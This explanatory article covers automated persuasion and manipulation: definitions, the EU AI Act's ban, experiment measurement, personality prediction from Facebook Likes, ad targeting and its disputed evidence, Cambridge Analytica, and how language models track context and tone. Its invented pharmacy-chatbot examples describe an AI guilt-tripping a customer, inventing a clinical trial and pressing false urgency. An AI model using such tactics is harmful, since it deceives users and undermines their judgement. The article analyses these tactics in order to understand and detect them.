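# Automated persuasion and manipulation by AI systems: methods, evidence and detection

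## What persuasion and manipulation are, and how their effects are measured

Automated persuasion is the use of computer systems to change what people believe or do. It has two main forms. In the older form, software uses records of people's behaviour to predict whom to approach and with which message. In the newer form, a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes the message or holds the whole conversation. Public debate about both forms tends to confuse the question of whether the systems change minds at all with the question of whether they do so by fair means. Answering the second question requires some definitions before any measurement.

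### Definitions

Researchers often define persuasion broadly, as any attempt to change a person's beliefs or behaviour through communication. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that also reports experiments, divides persuasion according to how the influence works. For example, a customer at a pharmacy complains of tiredness, and the assistant wants to sell her an iron supplement.

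The assistant might show the customer the label, explain that iron helps people who are low in it, and suggest a blood test if she is unsure. This is rational persuasion, because she can check the reasons and is persuaded only if she finds them sound.

Or the assistant might remark that a mother who cared about her children would not let herself get so run down. This gives her no evidence about iron. If she buys the pills because of it, the remark has worked by bypassing or weakening her judgement, which makes it manipulation. Deception is a special case of manipulation in which the manipulator deliberately causes a false belief, for example if the assistant invents a hospital trial in which the pills cured everyone.

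Coercion takes away a person's options, though her reasoning may remain sound. For example, the assistant might refuse to hand over the customer's prescription until she pays for the supplement. A nudge leaves every option open and changes only the setting in which she chooses, as when the assistant moves the pills to eye level beside the till.

Writers define "persuasion" differently. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, uses the word only for giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and contrasts it with manipulation. Under broader definitions, this is one kind of persuasion, called rational persuasion, so a finding that a chatbot "persuades" people does not show which kind it used.

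Nudges are hard to classify as either persuasion or manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) gives the case of a surgeon who tells a patient that an operation has a 90% survival rate, knowing that fewer patients would agree if they heard of a 10% fatality rate. Defenders reply that the surgeon has to put it one way or the other. But the fact that some influence is unavoidable does not by itself justify using it on purpose. Passengers on a crowded train can't avoid bumping into each other, and that does not excuse one who uses the crush to shove a rival out of the door.

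### Must manipulation bypass reason?

The customer did think about the remark about the children, so it is unclear whether the remark bypassed her reason or caused her to reason badly. Philosophers disagree about this, and different things count as manipulation depending on the answer.

If manipulation must literally bypass deliberation, almost nothing counts as manipulation. Guilt trips, flattery and peer pressure don't count, because the target still deliberates. A message in a shop's music, too quiet to notice, would count if such messages worked, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls their reputation wildly exaggerated.

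Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum propose a milder version, in which manipulation is hidden influence that the target is unaware of and could not easily become aware of. This definition covers the invented trial and the surgeon's choice of words, but not nagging, because people notice when they are being nagged. A broader definition could count every non-rational influence as manipulation, but it would then include gruesome pictures on cigarette packets and dressing well for a job interview.

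Other philosophers define manipulation without the idea of bypassing. On the trickery account, a manipulator leads someone into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, misplaced attention or unwarranted guilt. This account covers both the invented trial and the remark about the children, but it is harder to apply to an assistant who keeps asking until the customer pays to be left alone. The pressure account covers that assistant, since it treats manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion, but it does not cover quiet deceit. Most of its advocates claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation.

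In 1978, Joel Rudinow defined manipulation as influence through deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. The objection is that this definition does not explain what the two methods have in common. Massimo Renzo has since argued that manipulation turns people's capacity to reason against their own efforts to respond to the reasons they have. Shlomo Cohen doubts that manipulation can be strictly defined, and thinks cases can only be judged by how closely they resemble clear examples.

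The definition researchers choose determines what they count as manipulation. A definition limited to hidden influence would exclude a chatbot that openly begs its user not to leave, while one that covers every appeal to feeling would include an honest and vivid health warning. For studying chatbots, the most practical definition is close to Rudinow's, with manipulation understood as persuasion that works by bypassing or impairing a person's reasoning, for example through deception or by exploiting a weakness. Researchers can then search transcripts for recognisable tactics, such as false urgency or an appeal to guilt. These manipulative cues are signs of manipulation but not proof of it, since a message that seems to create false urgency may describe a real deadline.

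### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm from manipulation. Process harm lies in the attempt to get around a person's judgement, and they hold that it is present in every case of manipulation, even when the attempt fails. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt works and the resulting belief or action is bad for the person.

Either kind of harm can occur without the other. If the customer ignores the remark about her children and leaves, or buys the pills and happens to need them, she has suffered only process harm. Honest, non-manipulative advice can also turn out badly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few philosophers think that manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target, because people also object to being manipulated for their own good.

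Researchers roughly measure process harm by counting how often a model produces manipulative cues (its propensity), and outcome harm by measuring how much people's beliefs or actions change after talking to it (its efficacy). Efficacy can include the effects of legitimate persuasion, since a customer may change her mind partly because of a good argument and partly because of a guilt trip, and her final answer does not show how much each contributed. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call their measure "persuasive" rather than "manipulative" efficacy.

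### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act combines a test of impaired decision-making with a test of significant harm. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also cause them to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause significant harm to them or others, or be reasonably likely to. Article 5(1)(b) prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It has the same threshold of harm but does not require an impaired ability to decide.

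This wording is current. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual imagery of real people without their consent, but did not change either manipulation clause. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, contains the full amended text.

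The drafting history of the EU AI Act follows the philosophers' dispute rather closely. The first proposal covered only subliminal techniques, which matches the literal reading of "bypassing". The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* recounts that the European Parliament pressed to add manipulative and deceptive techniques. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (February 2025) interpret the law as now covering some influence that people notice but cannot resist.

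The manipulation also does not have to be intentional. The Commission notes that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or from training on human ratings if those techniques happen to be rated highly. The ban does not cover merely incidental manipulation, provided that the company has taken suitable precautions where significant harm is reasonably likely.

The Act does not define "significant harm". The Commission would look at how severe and lasting the harm is, whether it can be reversed, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Under Recital 29, common and lawful commercial practices, such as those in advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation. So Article 5 would probably not apply if a chatbot on the pharmacy's website used guilt to sell someone a cheap box of pills she did not need, but it probably would if the chatbot talked a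 heart patient into giving up prescribed medicine for the supplement.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, but about a year later the Future of Privacy Forum knew of no announced enforcement action, so what they cover in practice is still largely open to interpretation.

Researchers have to work below the legal threshold because they cannot ethically cause significant harm to volunteers. Akbulut and colleagues add that small harms to individuals may add up to a large one across a society. A developer testing a model before release can reliably observe only what the model writes, which is a reason to study process harm in its own right.

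### Language models, system prompts and post-training

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Given the words so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next word or fragment of a word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers then train the model further, typically on examples of good answers and on scores for its own answers. This post-training shapes how polite the model is, what it refuses and how hard it argues. The operator, the company or person who deploys the chatbot, can also write a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives along with the conversation and that the user normally does not see. Unlike post-training, a system prompt leaves the model itself unchanged. An operator with no technical skill can therefore turn a general chatbot into a supplement seller by writing a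 paragraph of English. Experimenters also use system prompts to compare two styles of persuasion in the same model.

### How a persuasion experiment works

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot can raise support for a tax on sugary drinks. They recruit 1,000 people and ask each to rate the tax from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly in favour). They then randomly assign people to two groups. One group talks to a chatbot whose system prompt tells it to argue for the tax. The other, the control group, does something else. Everyone rates the tax again, and the researchers compare the two groups' ratings.

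Experiments rely mainly on random assignment to isolate the effect of a conversation. People who choose to discuss taxes with a chatbot may differ from those who do not in age, politics or open-mindedness, and any of these could explain a difference in their views. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, including in ways that researchers did not record. The difference in views between the groups afterward then reflects the effect of the conversation plus chance variation, which shrinks as the groups grow. Researchers usually report this uncertainty as a confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fits the data.

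The first rating makes the estimate more precise because researchers can account for each person's starting view. But it may also alert participants to the purpose of the study, and some will then stick to their first answer to look consistent or change it to please the researchers.

The size and meaning of a measured effect depend on what the control group does, so two studies can report different numbers for this reason alone. In the simplest design, the control group only answers the questions. In a design with an active control, it does something comparable, such as chatting with the same model about gardening, so that the time spent and the novelty of the chatbot cannot explain the difference. In a stricter design, the control group reads a written case for the same side. In the Google DeepMind experiments, for instance, it read information cards that favoured one option. This comparison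 isolates what the conversation adds to the information, and the effect will often look smaller than it would against a chat about gardening.

Preregistration guards against selective reporting. A researcher with a full data set can try several outcomes, drop participants who weaken the result, split the sample by age or party, and report only the most favorable analysis. In a preregistered study, researchers file a dated plan before they collect the data, stating the main outcome, the sample size, the analysis and the rules for excluding participants. Readers can then compare the paper with the plan.

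These experiments do not reproduce ordinary life. As Simon puts it, researchers pay participants to sit down with a chatbot. Because the experiments ensure that participants see the message, they estimate only its effect on people who receive it, not whether it would reach anyone outside the study.

### Percentage points, standard deviations and odds ratios

If the average rating among people who talked to the chatbot rises from 40 to 54 while the control group stays at 40, the effect is 14 percentage points (pp), meaning 14 points on the 0–100 scale. If the control group had also risen, to 43, the effect would be 11 pp.

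A 14-point rise in the average does not mean that 14% of people changed sides. If everyone starts at 40 and moves to 54, the whole group crosses the midpoint. If half start at 20 and half at 60, and they move to 34 and 74, the average again rises from 40 to 54, but nobody crosses. The average also doesn't show how evenly people moved, since it would rise by the same 14 points if a fifth of them shifted by 70 and the rest stayed put. Simon compares a shift of about 10 points to going into a bar mildly opposed to beer and coming out lukewarm about it, still preferring white wine.

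The outcome can also be yes or no, such as whether someone buys the supplement. If 40% of the control group and 54% of the chatbot group buy it, the effect is again 14 pp, but here that does mean 14 extra buyers in every 100 people.

Not every study uses a 0–100 scale, so researchers often convert effects into standard deviations (SD), a measure of the typical spread of answers around the average. If ratings of the tax have an SD of 28, a shift of 14 pp is 14 ÷ 28 = 0.5 SD. On a seven-point scale with an SD of 1.5, a shift of 0.75 points is also 0.5 SD. When answers follow a bell curve, a 0.5 SD shift puts the average person in the chatbot group above about 69% of the control group. The converted figure also depends on how much answers vary within the sample. The same 14 pp shift would be 0.7 SD in a sample of like-minded people whose ratings had an SD of 20.

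For yes-or-no outcomes, many papers report an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. In the control group, the odds of buying are 0.40 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.67. In the chatbot group, they are 0.54 ÷ 0.46, or about 1.17. Dividing the second by the first gives an odds ratio of about 1.76. A ratio of 1 would mean no effect. It is easy to misread 1.76 as 76% more buyers, but the increase is 35%, from 40 buyers in 100 to 54. An odds ratio also does not show the starting rate. If the chatbot raised sales from 1% of customers to 1.75%, the odds ratio would again be about 1.76, but there would be less than one extra buyer per 100 customers.

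## Targeting people from records of their behaviour

For most of the history of online advertising, people wrote the messages and software chose who would see them, and much advertising still works this way. The software uses structured data, in tables with a row for each person and columns for the pages they liked, the links they clicked and the things they bought. Systems differ in what they predict from these tables, which may be a person's character, their chance of buying something, how much an advertisement would change that chance, or the kind of appeal most likely to work on them.

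### Predicting personality from Facebook Likes

Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) gave the standard demonstration of trait prediction in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*. They studied 58,466 American volunteers who had used myPersonality, a Facebook app offering psychological tests, and shared their profiles with it. The profiles included their Likes, which Facebook users click to show approval of a band, brand, slogan or almost anything else.

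The researchers built a table with a row for each volunteer and a column for each of 55,814 Likes. They entered 1 where a volunteer had liked the item and 0 everywhere else. The average volunteer had 170 Likes, so nearly all of the table's three billion cells contained a 0.

A table this wide is awkward to use directly, and many of its columns contain overlapping information, since people who like one heavy-metal band tend to like others. Kosinski and colleagues therefore compressed it with singular-value decomposition, which finds the weighted combinations of columns that best reproduce the whole table. One combination might give large weights to metal bands and horror films, and a volunteer's score on it would show how closely her Likes follow that pattern. The researchers generally kept the 100 strongest combinations, replacing each person's 55,814 entries with 100 scores.

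The last step was ordinary regression. To predict age, they fitted the equation

age = α + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + … + β₁₀₀C₁₀₀

where the Cs are a volunteer's 100 scores and the βs are weights chosen to fit volunteers of known age. For yes-or-no attributes they used logistic regression, which turns the same kind of sum into a probability. They fitted each model on nine tenths of the volunteers and tested it on the remaining tenth, then rotated until every tenth had served as the test.

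| Attribute | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| African American or white | 95% |
| Male or female | 93% |
| Gay or straight, men | 88% |
| Democrat or Republican | 85% |
| Christian or Muslim | 82% |
| Gay or straight, women | 75% |
| Relationship status; use of alcohol, cigarettes or drugs | 65–73% |
| Parents separated before the user turned 21 | 60% |

The 88% means that if someone picks one gay man and one straight man at random, the model gives the gay man the higher probability in 88% of such pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. It does not mean that the model is right about 88% of men. Suppose a cut-off catches 80% of gay men and wrongly flags 20% of straight men, which is roughly what such a score allows. About 4.3% of the men in the sample counted as gay, so among 1,000 of them the model would flag 34 of the 43 gay men and 191 of the 957 straight men. Only about 15% of the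 men it flagged would be gay. An advertiser can tolerate that error rate because showing an advertisement to the wrong person costs very little. But Kosinski and colleagues warn that even an incorrect prediction could endanger someone's freedom or life.

For attributes on a scale, the researchers reported the correlation between predicted and actual values, where 0 is no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.75 for age, 0.43 for openness to experience, 0.40 for extraversion, and 0.30 or less for the other three traits in the standard five-factor model of personality. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.40 puts a person on the correct side of the average about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The openness result looks better when compared with the questionnaire's own reliability, but partly because that reliability is low. People who took the questionnaire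 twice produced scores that correlated at only 0.50.

Later work has produced similar figures. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* summarises a meta-analysis that found average correlations ranging from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion.

Few of the useful Likes explicitly revealed the trait they helped predict. Fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked an explicitly gay group, so the model relied on weaker but more popular signs, such as liking Britney Spears. Liking curly fries was among the best predictors of high intelligence, for no obvious reason. People therefore can't keep a trait private just by avoiding the Likes that explicitly reveal it. Even one randomly chosen Like had some predictive power, though each further Like added less than the one before.

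### Look-alike audiences and uplift models

Most advertisers don't need to know anyone's personality. For example, the maker of an iron supplement could upload a list of 2,000 customers to an advertising platform and ask for a look-alike audience, meaning other users whose records resemble the customers'.

The platform can compare people efficiently because it has already compressed their histories, much as Kosinski and colleagues compressed their table. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) describes the compressed histories that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, uses to rank advertisements. Each user is represented by 72 numbers that encode the pages they have liked, how often they have clicked on advertisements, and much else. A simple look-alike system builds an audience from the users whose numbers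 are closest to those of existing customers, so nobody has to work out what those customers have in common.

Resemblance to a customer is a good sign that someone will buy, but it is a poor guide to whether an advertisement would change what she does. A woman who buys iron tablets every month will come near the top of the list and would have bought them anyway. An uplift model tries to predict the difference that the message makes:

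uplift = predicted response if contacted − predicted response if not contacted

Ranking people by their chance of buying can give a very different order from ranking them by uplift, as an invented example shows. A regular customer has a 90% chance of buying if she gets an email and 89% if she does not, so her uplift is 1 percentage point. An email raises the chance for a tired new parent who has never considered taking iron from 5% to 20%, an uplift of 15 points. For a customer who has forgotten her subscription and would cancel it if reminded, an email lowers the chance from 80% to 60%, an uplift of minus 20 points. Emailing 1,000 people of each kind would gain 10 sales from the regulars and 150 from the new parents, but lose 200 from the forgetful subscribers. A model that ranked people by their chance of buying would email the regulars first and the subscribers next.

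Nobody can observe an individual's uplift, because she either received the email or did not. To estimate it, the company runs an experiment in which it emails a random half of a sample, then fits one model to each half. A new person's estimated uplift is the difference between the two models' predictions. When advertising effects are small, the errors in the predictions can easily be larger than this difference, so a careful company runs a second random trial to check that contact has more effect on people with high predicted uplift. Meta's Lift tests also use random assignment, but to measure the effect of a whole campaign. They withhold its advertisements from a random group of users and compare purchases.

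Marketers call people with high uplift "persuadables". Econsultancy, a marketing trade publisher, complains that uplift models do not explain why these people are persuadable, and recommends a method that focuses on the appeal.

### Persuasion profiles

*Selecting Effective Means to Any End* (Kaptein and Eckles, 2010) discusses the future and ethics of persuasion profiling. A persuasion profile is a record of how one person responds to different kinds of appeal, such as an expert's endorsement (authority), the behaviour of other customers (consensus) or a limited supply (scarcity). Unlike a shop's recommendation system, which adapts what it offers to each customer, a persuasion profile adapts how the product is sold, so a bookshop's profile could in principle help to sell insurance.

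A company can profile a customer's susceptibility to different kinds of appeal by giving her a questionnaire or by recording how she responds to each kind. *Personalizing persuasive technologies*, by Kaptein, Markopoulos and colleagues, describes both approaches. In a simple version of the behavioural approach, the system starts every customer at the average response rate, say 20% for each appeal, as though she had already responded to 2 of 10 messages of each kind. If she ignores three authority messages, her estimated response rate for authority falls to 2 in 13, or 15%. If she responds to one of two consensus messages, her estimate for consensus rises to 3 in 12, or 25%. The system then sends her mostly consensus messages, but it occasionally tries the other appeals in case the early results were luck.

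*Adaptive persuasive messaging to increase service retention* (Kaptein and van Halteren, 2012) reports a field trial with 1,129 people in which persuasion profiles made email reminders more effective. In another trial, researchers recognised passers-by from their phones' Bluetooth signals and displayed a message encouraging them to take the stairs. More people took the stairs when a profile selected the message than when the researchers selected it at random. This comparison separates the benefit of choosing the right appeal from the benefit of showing any message at all.

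The calculation does not distinguish a sound reason from a pressure tactic. If a customer pays whenever a message contains false urgency, the system will keep sending her such messages, even if no one at the company has decided to exploit this weakness or knows she has it.

### Three advertising experiments

Predicting a trait helps an advertiser only if people respond better to messages that suit it. *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) tested this in three real advertising campaigns. Facebook let advertisers target people associated with particular Likes, though not people with particular personality traits. The researchers used the myPersonality data to find Likes whose followers scored high or low on a trait, then entered those Likes into Facebook's advertising tool. This let them target people by personality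 without seeing data on any of those individuals. For example, they used "Making People Laugh" to target extraverts and "Stargate" to target introverts.

This gave them one Like per person, a weak signal. Followers of the extraverted Likes averaged 0.54 standard deviations above the mean for extraversion, but followers of the introverted Likes averaged only 0.20 below it. If scores in the second group follow a bell curve with the usual spread, about 42% of the "introverts" were more extraverted than average.

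The largest campaign ran for seven days and advertised a British beauty retailer to women aged 18 to 40. Designers made five advertisements for extraverts and five for introverts, and the researchers showed each set to both audiences.

| Audience | Advertisements | People reached | Purchases | Purchases per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introverted | Introverted (matching) | 762,197 | 121 | 159 |
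| Introverted | Extraverted | 762,218 | 62 | 81 |
| Extraverted | Extraverted (matching) | 814,308 | 117 | 144 |
| Extraverted | Introverted | 791,270 | 90 | 114 |

The matching rows add up to 238 purchases among 1,576,505 people, or 151 per million. The mismatched rows add up to 152 purchases among 1,553,488 people, or 98 per million. The ratio of these rates, 1.54, is the source of the widely repeated claim that psychological targeting raises sales by about 50%. The difference between them is about 53 extra purchases per million people reached, with a margin of error of roughly 25. Most of the gain came from the introverted audience. Among the extraverts, the difference of 30 per million is small enough to be due to chance.

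Both figures are correct. The retailer spent about £1,920 on each side of the comparison, so a purchase cost it about £8 with matching advertisements and nearly £13 with mismatched ones, which is a considerable saving for the retailer. For someone worried about mass manipulation, the more relevant fact is that about 99.98% of the women who saw a matching advertisement bought nothing.

The matching and mismatched advertisements had the same click rate, 0.33%. The difference in purchases arose entirely after the click. About 4.6% of those who clicked on a matching advertisement bought something, compared with 3.0% of those who clicked on a mismatched one. The matching advertisements may have made women more willing to buy, and may also have drawn clicks from a different set of women.

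The other two campaigns were smaller and had mixed results. For a crossword app, Matz and colleagues matched advertisements to people's openness, a preference for novelty over convention. Matching raised the share of people who installed the app from 0.51% to 0.66%. Nearly all the gain came from people low in openness. In that group, the traditional advertisement did more than twice as well as the unconventional one. People high in openness installed the app slightly more often after seeing the traditional advertisement, but that difference could have been due to chance.

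For a bubble-shooting game, Matz and colleagues tailored the advertising to the company's existing audience, which turned out to be introverted. They replaced the usual advertising text, which began "Ready? FIRE!", with a gentler one about winding down after a hard day. The installation rate rose from 0.32% to 0.37%. The campaign had no extraverted audience for comparison, so the gentler text may simply have been better advertising, although the researchers cite further evidence that its general appeal does not explain the entire gain.

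### The dispute over who saw which advertisement

Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected in 2018 that the campaigns were not randomised experiments. Matz and colleagues chose the audiences and the advertisements, but Facebook decided, non-randomly, which members of each audience saw which advertisement.

Each time a user is about to see an advertisement, the platform holds an automatic auction. The winner depends on each advertiser's bid and the platform's estimate of how likely the user is to respond to that advertisement. Two advertisements aimed at the same audience can therefore reach different kinds of people. Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, give the example of a landscaper who compares an advertisement about beautiful gardens with one about saving water. The platform may show the water-saving one mostly to nature lovers, who might have responded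 well to anything from this landscaper. If the water-saving advertisement gets more clicks, the landscaper can't tell whether the message or the audience was responsible.

The effect could be large enough to produce the beauty retailer's result. Suppose half the introverted audience are keen cosmetics buyers who purchase at a rate of 200 per million, the other half purchase at 50 per million, and the advertisement's style doesn't affect how much either half buys. If 70% of the people who see the introverted advertisement are keen buyers, it will produce 155 purchases per million. If only 30% of the people who see the extraverted one are keen buyers, it will produce 95. Without any persuasion, the gap would be 60, slightly bigger than the 53 that Matz and colleagues found.

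Uneven delivery of this kind is common. Burtch and four colleagues examined 181,890 comparisons of advertisements that Meta's customers ran in 2025. Four of the five researchers were on Meta's payroll. They compared the advertisements' audiences on many characteristics, and 22% of the differences exceeded 0.2 standard deviations. In Lift tests, where the control group is a random sample that sees no advertisement from the campaign, the figure was 0.16%. They regard the unevenness as a deliberate feature because it shows advertisers how a campaign would perform in practice. They found no sign of it in the 20 tests that used the same settings for every advertisement. *On the persistent mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B tests* (Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 133 published studies that used platforms' testing tools and found that most were wrongly presented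 as randomised experiments.

Matz and colleagues agreed that such algorithms can threaten field studies in general, but argued in their *Reply to Eckles et al* that this was very unlikely to explain their own pattern of results. In the beauty campaign, each set of advertisements did better in the audience it was designed for. This rules out the simplest version of the objection, that Facebook merely sent one set to better customers, because that set would then have done better in both audiences. But an algorithm that looks for the people most likely to respond to each advertisement could produce the same pattern. The crossword campaign also gives some reason for suspicion. In the low-openness audience, where nearly all the gain occurred, the matching advertisement reached 18,210 people and the other only 8,926. One would not expect this imbalance from an even split, though different budgets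 or bids could explain it.

A retailer gains either way, but the dispute matters for the study of persuasion because the extra sales may come partly from Facebook finding willing buyers rather than from advertisements changing people's minds. A properly randomised experiment gives modest support to the sceptics. *The effects of trait-based personalization in social media advertising* (2021) reports on 936 people who saw varied Facebook advertisements for a phone or a soft drink. Matching the advertisement to their personality had limited effects. Matching it to the appeals they were susceptible to, especially authority, made them more inclined to engage with the post, which fits the idea behind persuasion profiles. However, the experiment measured what people said they intended to do, and such intentions are much easier to shift than purchases.

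### Political microtargeting

Political microtargeting applies the same methods to voters. In *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023), Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues avoided the delivery problem by deciding themselves who saw which advertisement. According to MIT News, they first showed more than 23,000 people either basic information about a policy or one of many video advertisements about it. The policies were a universal basic income and the US Citizenship Act of 2021, an immigration bill. They then used the results to train a model to predict which video would work best on which kind of person. The model is close to an uplift model, but it chooses among messages instead of people.

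The researchers then tested the model on more than 5,000 new participants. Some saw a video the model picked for them based on one to four of their characteristics. Others saw either the video that had performed best overall or one chosen at random. A control group again saw only the basic information.

Targeting by a single characteristic, such as party affiliation, was about 70% more effective than showing everyone the best video. For example, if the best video had moved support by 3 points, the targeted ones would have moved it by about 5. Adding more characteristics, such as age and moral values, brought no further benefit. The advantage of targeting varied a good deal between the two policies.

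In a separate experiment, the researchers simulated a campaign that could choose which issue to raise with each voter. They found no evidence that targeting beat sending everyone the same well-tested advertisement, according to a passage that the law firm Gilbert + Tobin quotes from the paper. Targeting did clearly beat a campaign that neither tested its advertisements nor targeted them, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from testing.

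The finding about the number of characteristics fits poorly with the popular view that microtargeting gets its power from thousands of intimate facts about each voter. A campaign can often learn a voter's party without any data from Facebook. David Rand, one of the researchers, concluded that targeting is often a good idea but is "clearly not mind control". He also pointed out that a shop learns whether its advertisement led to a sale and can keep adjusting, while a campaign rarely has reliable information on how people voted. Voters can also scroll past the videos, which the study's participants could not do.

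### Cambridge Analytica

Much of the public alarm about microtargeting goes back to Cambridge Analytica, a British consultancy that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. In 2014 the academic Aleksandr Kogan ran a personality-quiz app that collected Facebook data on its users and their friends, and he passed data from it to the company. A few hundred thousand people used the app, but Facebook later estimated that the data of up to 87 million might have been shared.

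In December 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission found that Cambridge Analytica had deceived the app's users with false assurances that the app would not collect their names or other identifying information. In July of that year, Facebook had agreed to pay the Commission a $5 billion penalty over its handling of users' privacy.

The UK Information Commissioner's Office, which had seized the company's computers, reported to Parliament in October 2020 that the company had mostly used well-known methods and commonly available technology. Its models had some success with people whose data had trained them, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Internal messages showed that some staff doubted the predictions and worried about the gap between the company's marketing and its work. The Office also found that the company had not worked on the Brexit referendum campaign, beyond some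 early inquiries about data held by the UK Independence Party. Neither regulator measured whether the advertisements had changed anyone's vote.

### What the records leave out

All these methods depend on what someone decided in advance to record. The table may show that a woman bought iron tablets on 3 March, but not that she bought them for her mother. If a person likes a politician's page, the table has a 1 whether they admire the politician or want to argue in the comments. The same Like can also come to indicate something different over time. Matz and colleagues suggest that liking *Game of Thrones* may have been a good sign of introversion when the series began in 2011, but a worse one as its audience grew.

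A company can add columns for some of this, such as the purpose of a purchase or a score for the tone of a customer's emails. But each column records only the distinction its designer thought of, and it is hard to predict how people will phrase things. "I suppose I could try it" may be a yes, a polite refusal or a request for more information, depending on the speaker and the conversation so far.

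The software is also limited to messages people have written. It can choose among five advertisements or three kinds of appeal, but unlike a language model, it cannot write a new advertisement or answer a question. If the customer replied to a reminder by saying that her doctor had told her to avoid iron, a persuasion profile would record only that an authority appeal had failed, and the software might next send her an email saying that stocks were running low.

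## How language models handle meaning, tone and context when they persuade

Unlike a persuasion profile, a language model computes each reply from the text of the whole conversation.

### Vectors, attention and next-word probabilities

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one, called its embedding. An embedding is a vector, often of several thousand numbers, that marks a position in a space with one dimension per number. Training sets the numbers, and words that people use in similar ways end up close together, so "cheap" lies nearer to "affordable" than to "purple".

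A word's embedding is the same wherever it occurs. It can't show whether "afford" comes from someone who is broke or someone who is haggling. A step called attention adds that information. From each token's vector, the model computes a query, a key and a value, which are three more vectors. It compares the current token's query with the key of each token so far by multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the products. After some rescaling, this gives every token a score, and the model converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

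weight of a token = e^(its score) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all the tokens

The model then multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds the results to the current token's vector. Models make many such comparisons in parallel and repeat the process through dozens of layers, with further calculations in between. By the later layers, the vector for "afford" depends on much of what came before it.

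The model uses the final vector at the end of the conversation to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. The same formula turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. The model then picks a token, usually with some randomness.

### A worked example: "I can't afford it"

The following invented example treats each whole remark as a single token and uses two numbers per vector instead of thousands. The first number stands for hardship and the second for bargaining, though the numbers in real vectors rarely have such clear meanings.

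Suppose a customer tells a pharmacy's chatbot "I can't afford it", and the model initially represents this objection as the vector (1, 1). In one conversation she has already said "thanks" and "I lost my job", and in another "thanks" and "it's cheaper online". In both, the attention score is 0 for "thanks" and 2.2 for the other remark. Since e^0 is 1 and e^2.2 is about 9, the attention weights are about 0.1 and 0.9. The value vectors are (0, 0) for "thanks", (2, 0) for the lost job and (0, 2) for the online price. The objection's vector therefore becomes (1, 1) + 0.9 × (2, 0) = (2.8, 1) after the lost job, and (1, 2.8) after the online price.

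Three candidate replies have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0.6). Multiplying each by the objection's vector gives the scores, and the formula above gives the probabilities.

| Candidate reply | Score after "I lost my job" | Probability | Score after "it's cheaper online" | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Leave it for now." | 2.8 | 78% | 1.0 | 11% |
| "We can lower the price." | 1.0 | 13% | 2.8 | 67% |
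| "It's less than a coffee a day." | 0.6 | 9% | 1.68 | 22% |

The customer used the same four words both times, but the most likely reply changed from dropping the sale to offering a discount. The system prompt is also part of the text, so an instruction to sell hard could make the coffee line more likely in both conversations.

In a conversation, the customer's messages provide data that profiling has to collect beforehand, and the model can respond to her actual objection. The model has only what she chooses to type and what the operator adds, so it has no record of what she bought last month unless someone puts it in the prompt.

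### Emotion and tone inside a model

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic found something similar in a real model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. They had it write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions and recorded its activations (the numbers inside the model as it processes text). They averaged the activations for each emotion, then subtracted the average across all emotions to get an "emotion vector" for each one. These vectors represent concepts of emotions, and the researchers stress that the vectors do not imply that the model feels anything.

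In one test, a user wrote that a ten-year marriage had been either "really hard" or "really good" lately, then described plans for an anniversary party in identical words. In the early layers, the model's activations for the two versions differed mainly at the changed word. In the late layers, the difference persisted through the description of the party and was pronounced just before the reply, where the "happy" vector was much more active in the good version.

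The model also represented the user's tone separately from its own. It encoded the current speaker's emotion and the other party's along almost unrelated directions, and did the same for any two characters in a dialogue. Across eight prompts, such as a user announcing that they had put their retirement savings into cryptocurrency, the emotion vectors just before the reply correlated at 0.87 with those during it, compared with 0.59 for those at the end of the user's message. So the model had largely set the tone of its reply before producing the first word, and was not just echoing the user's mood.

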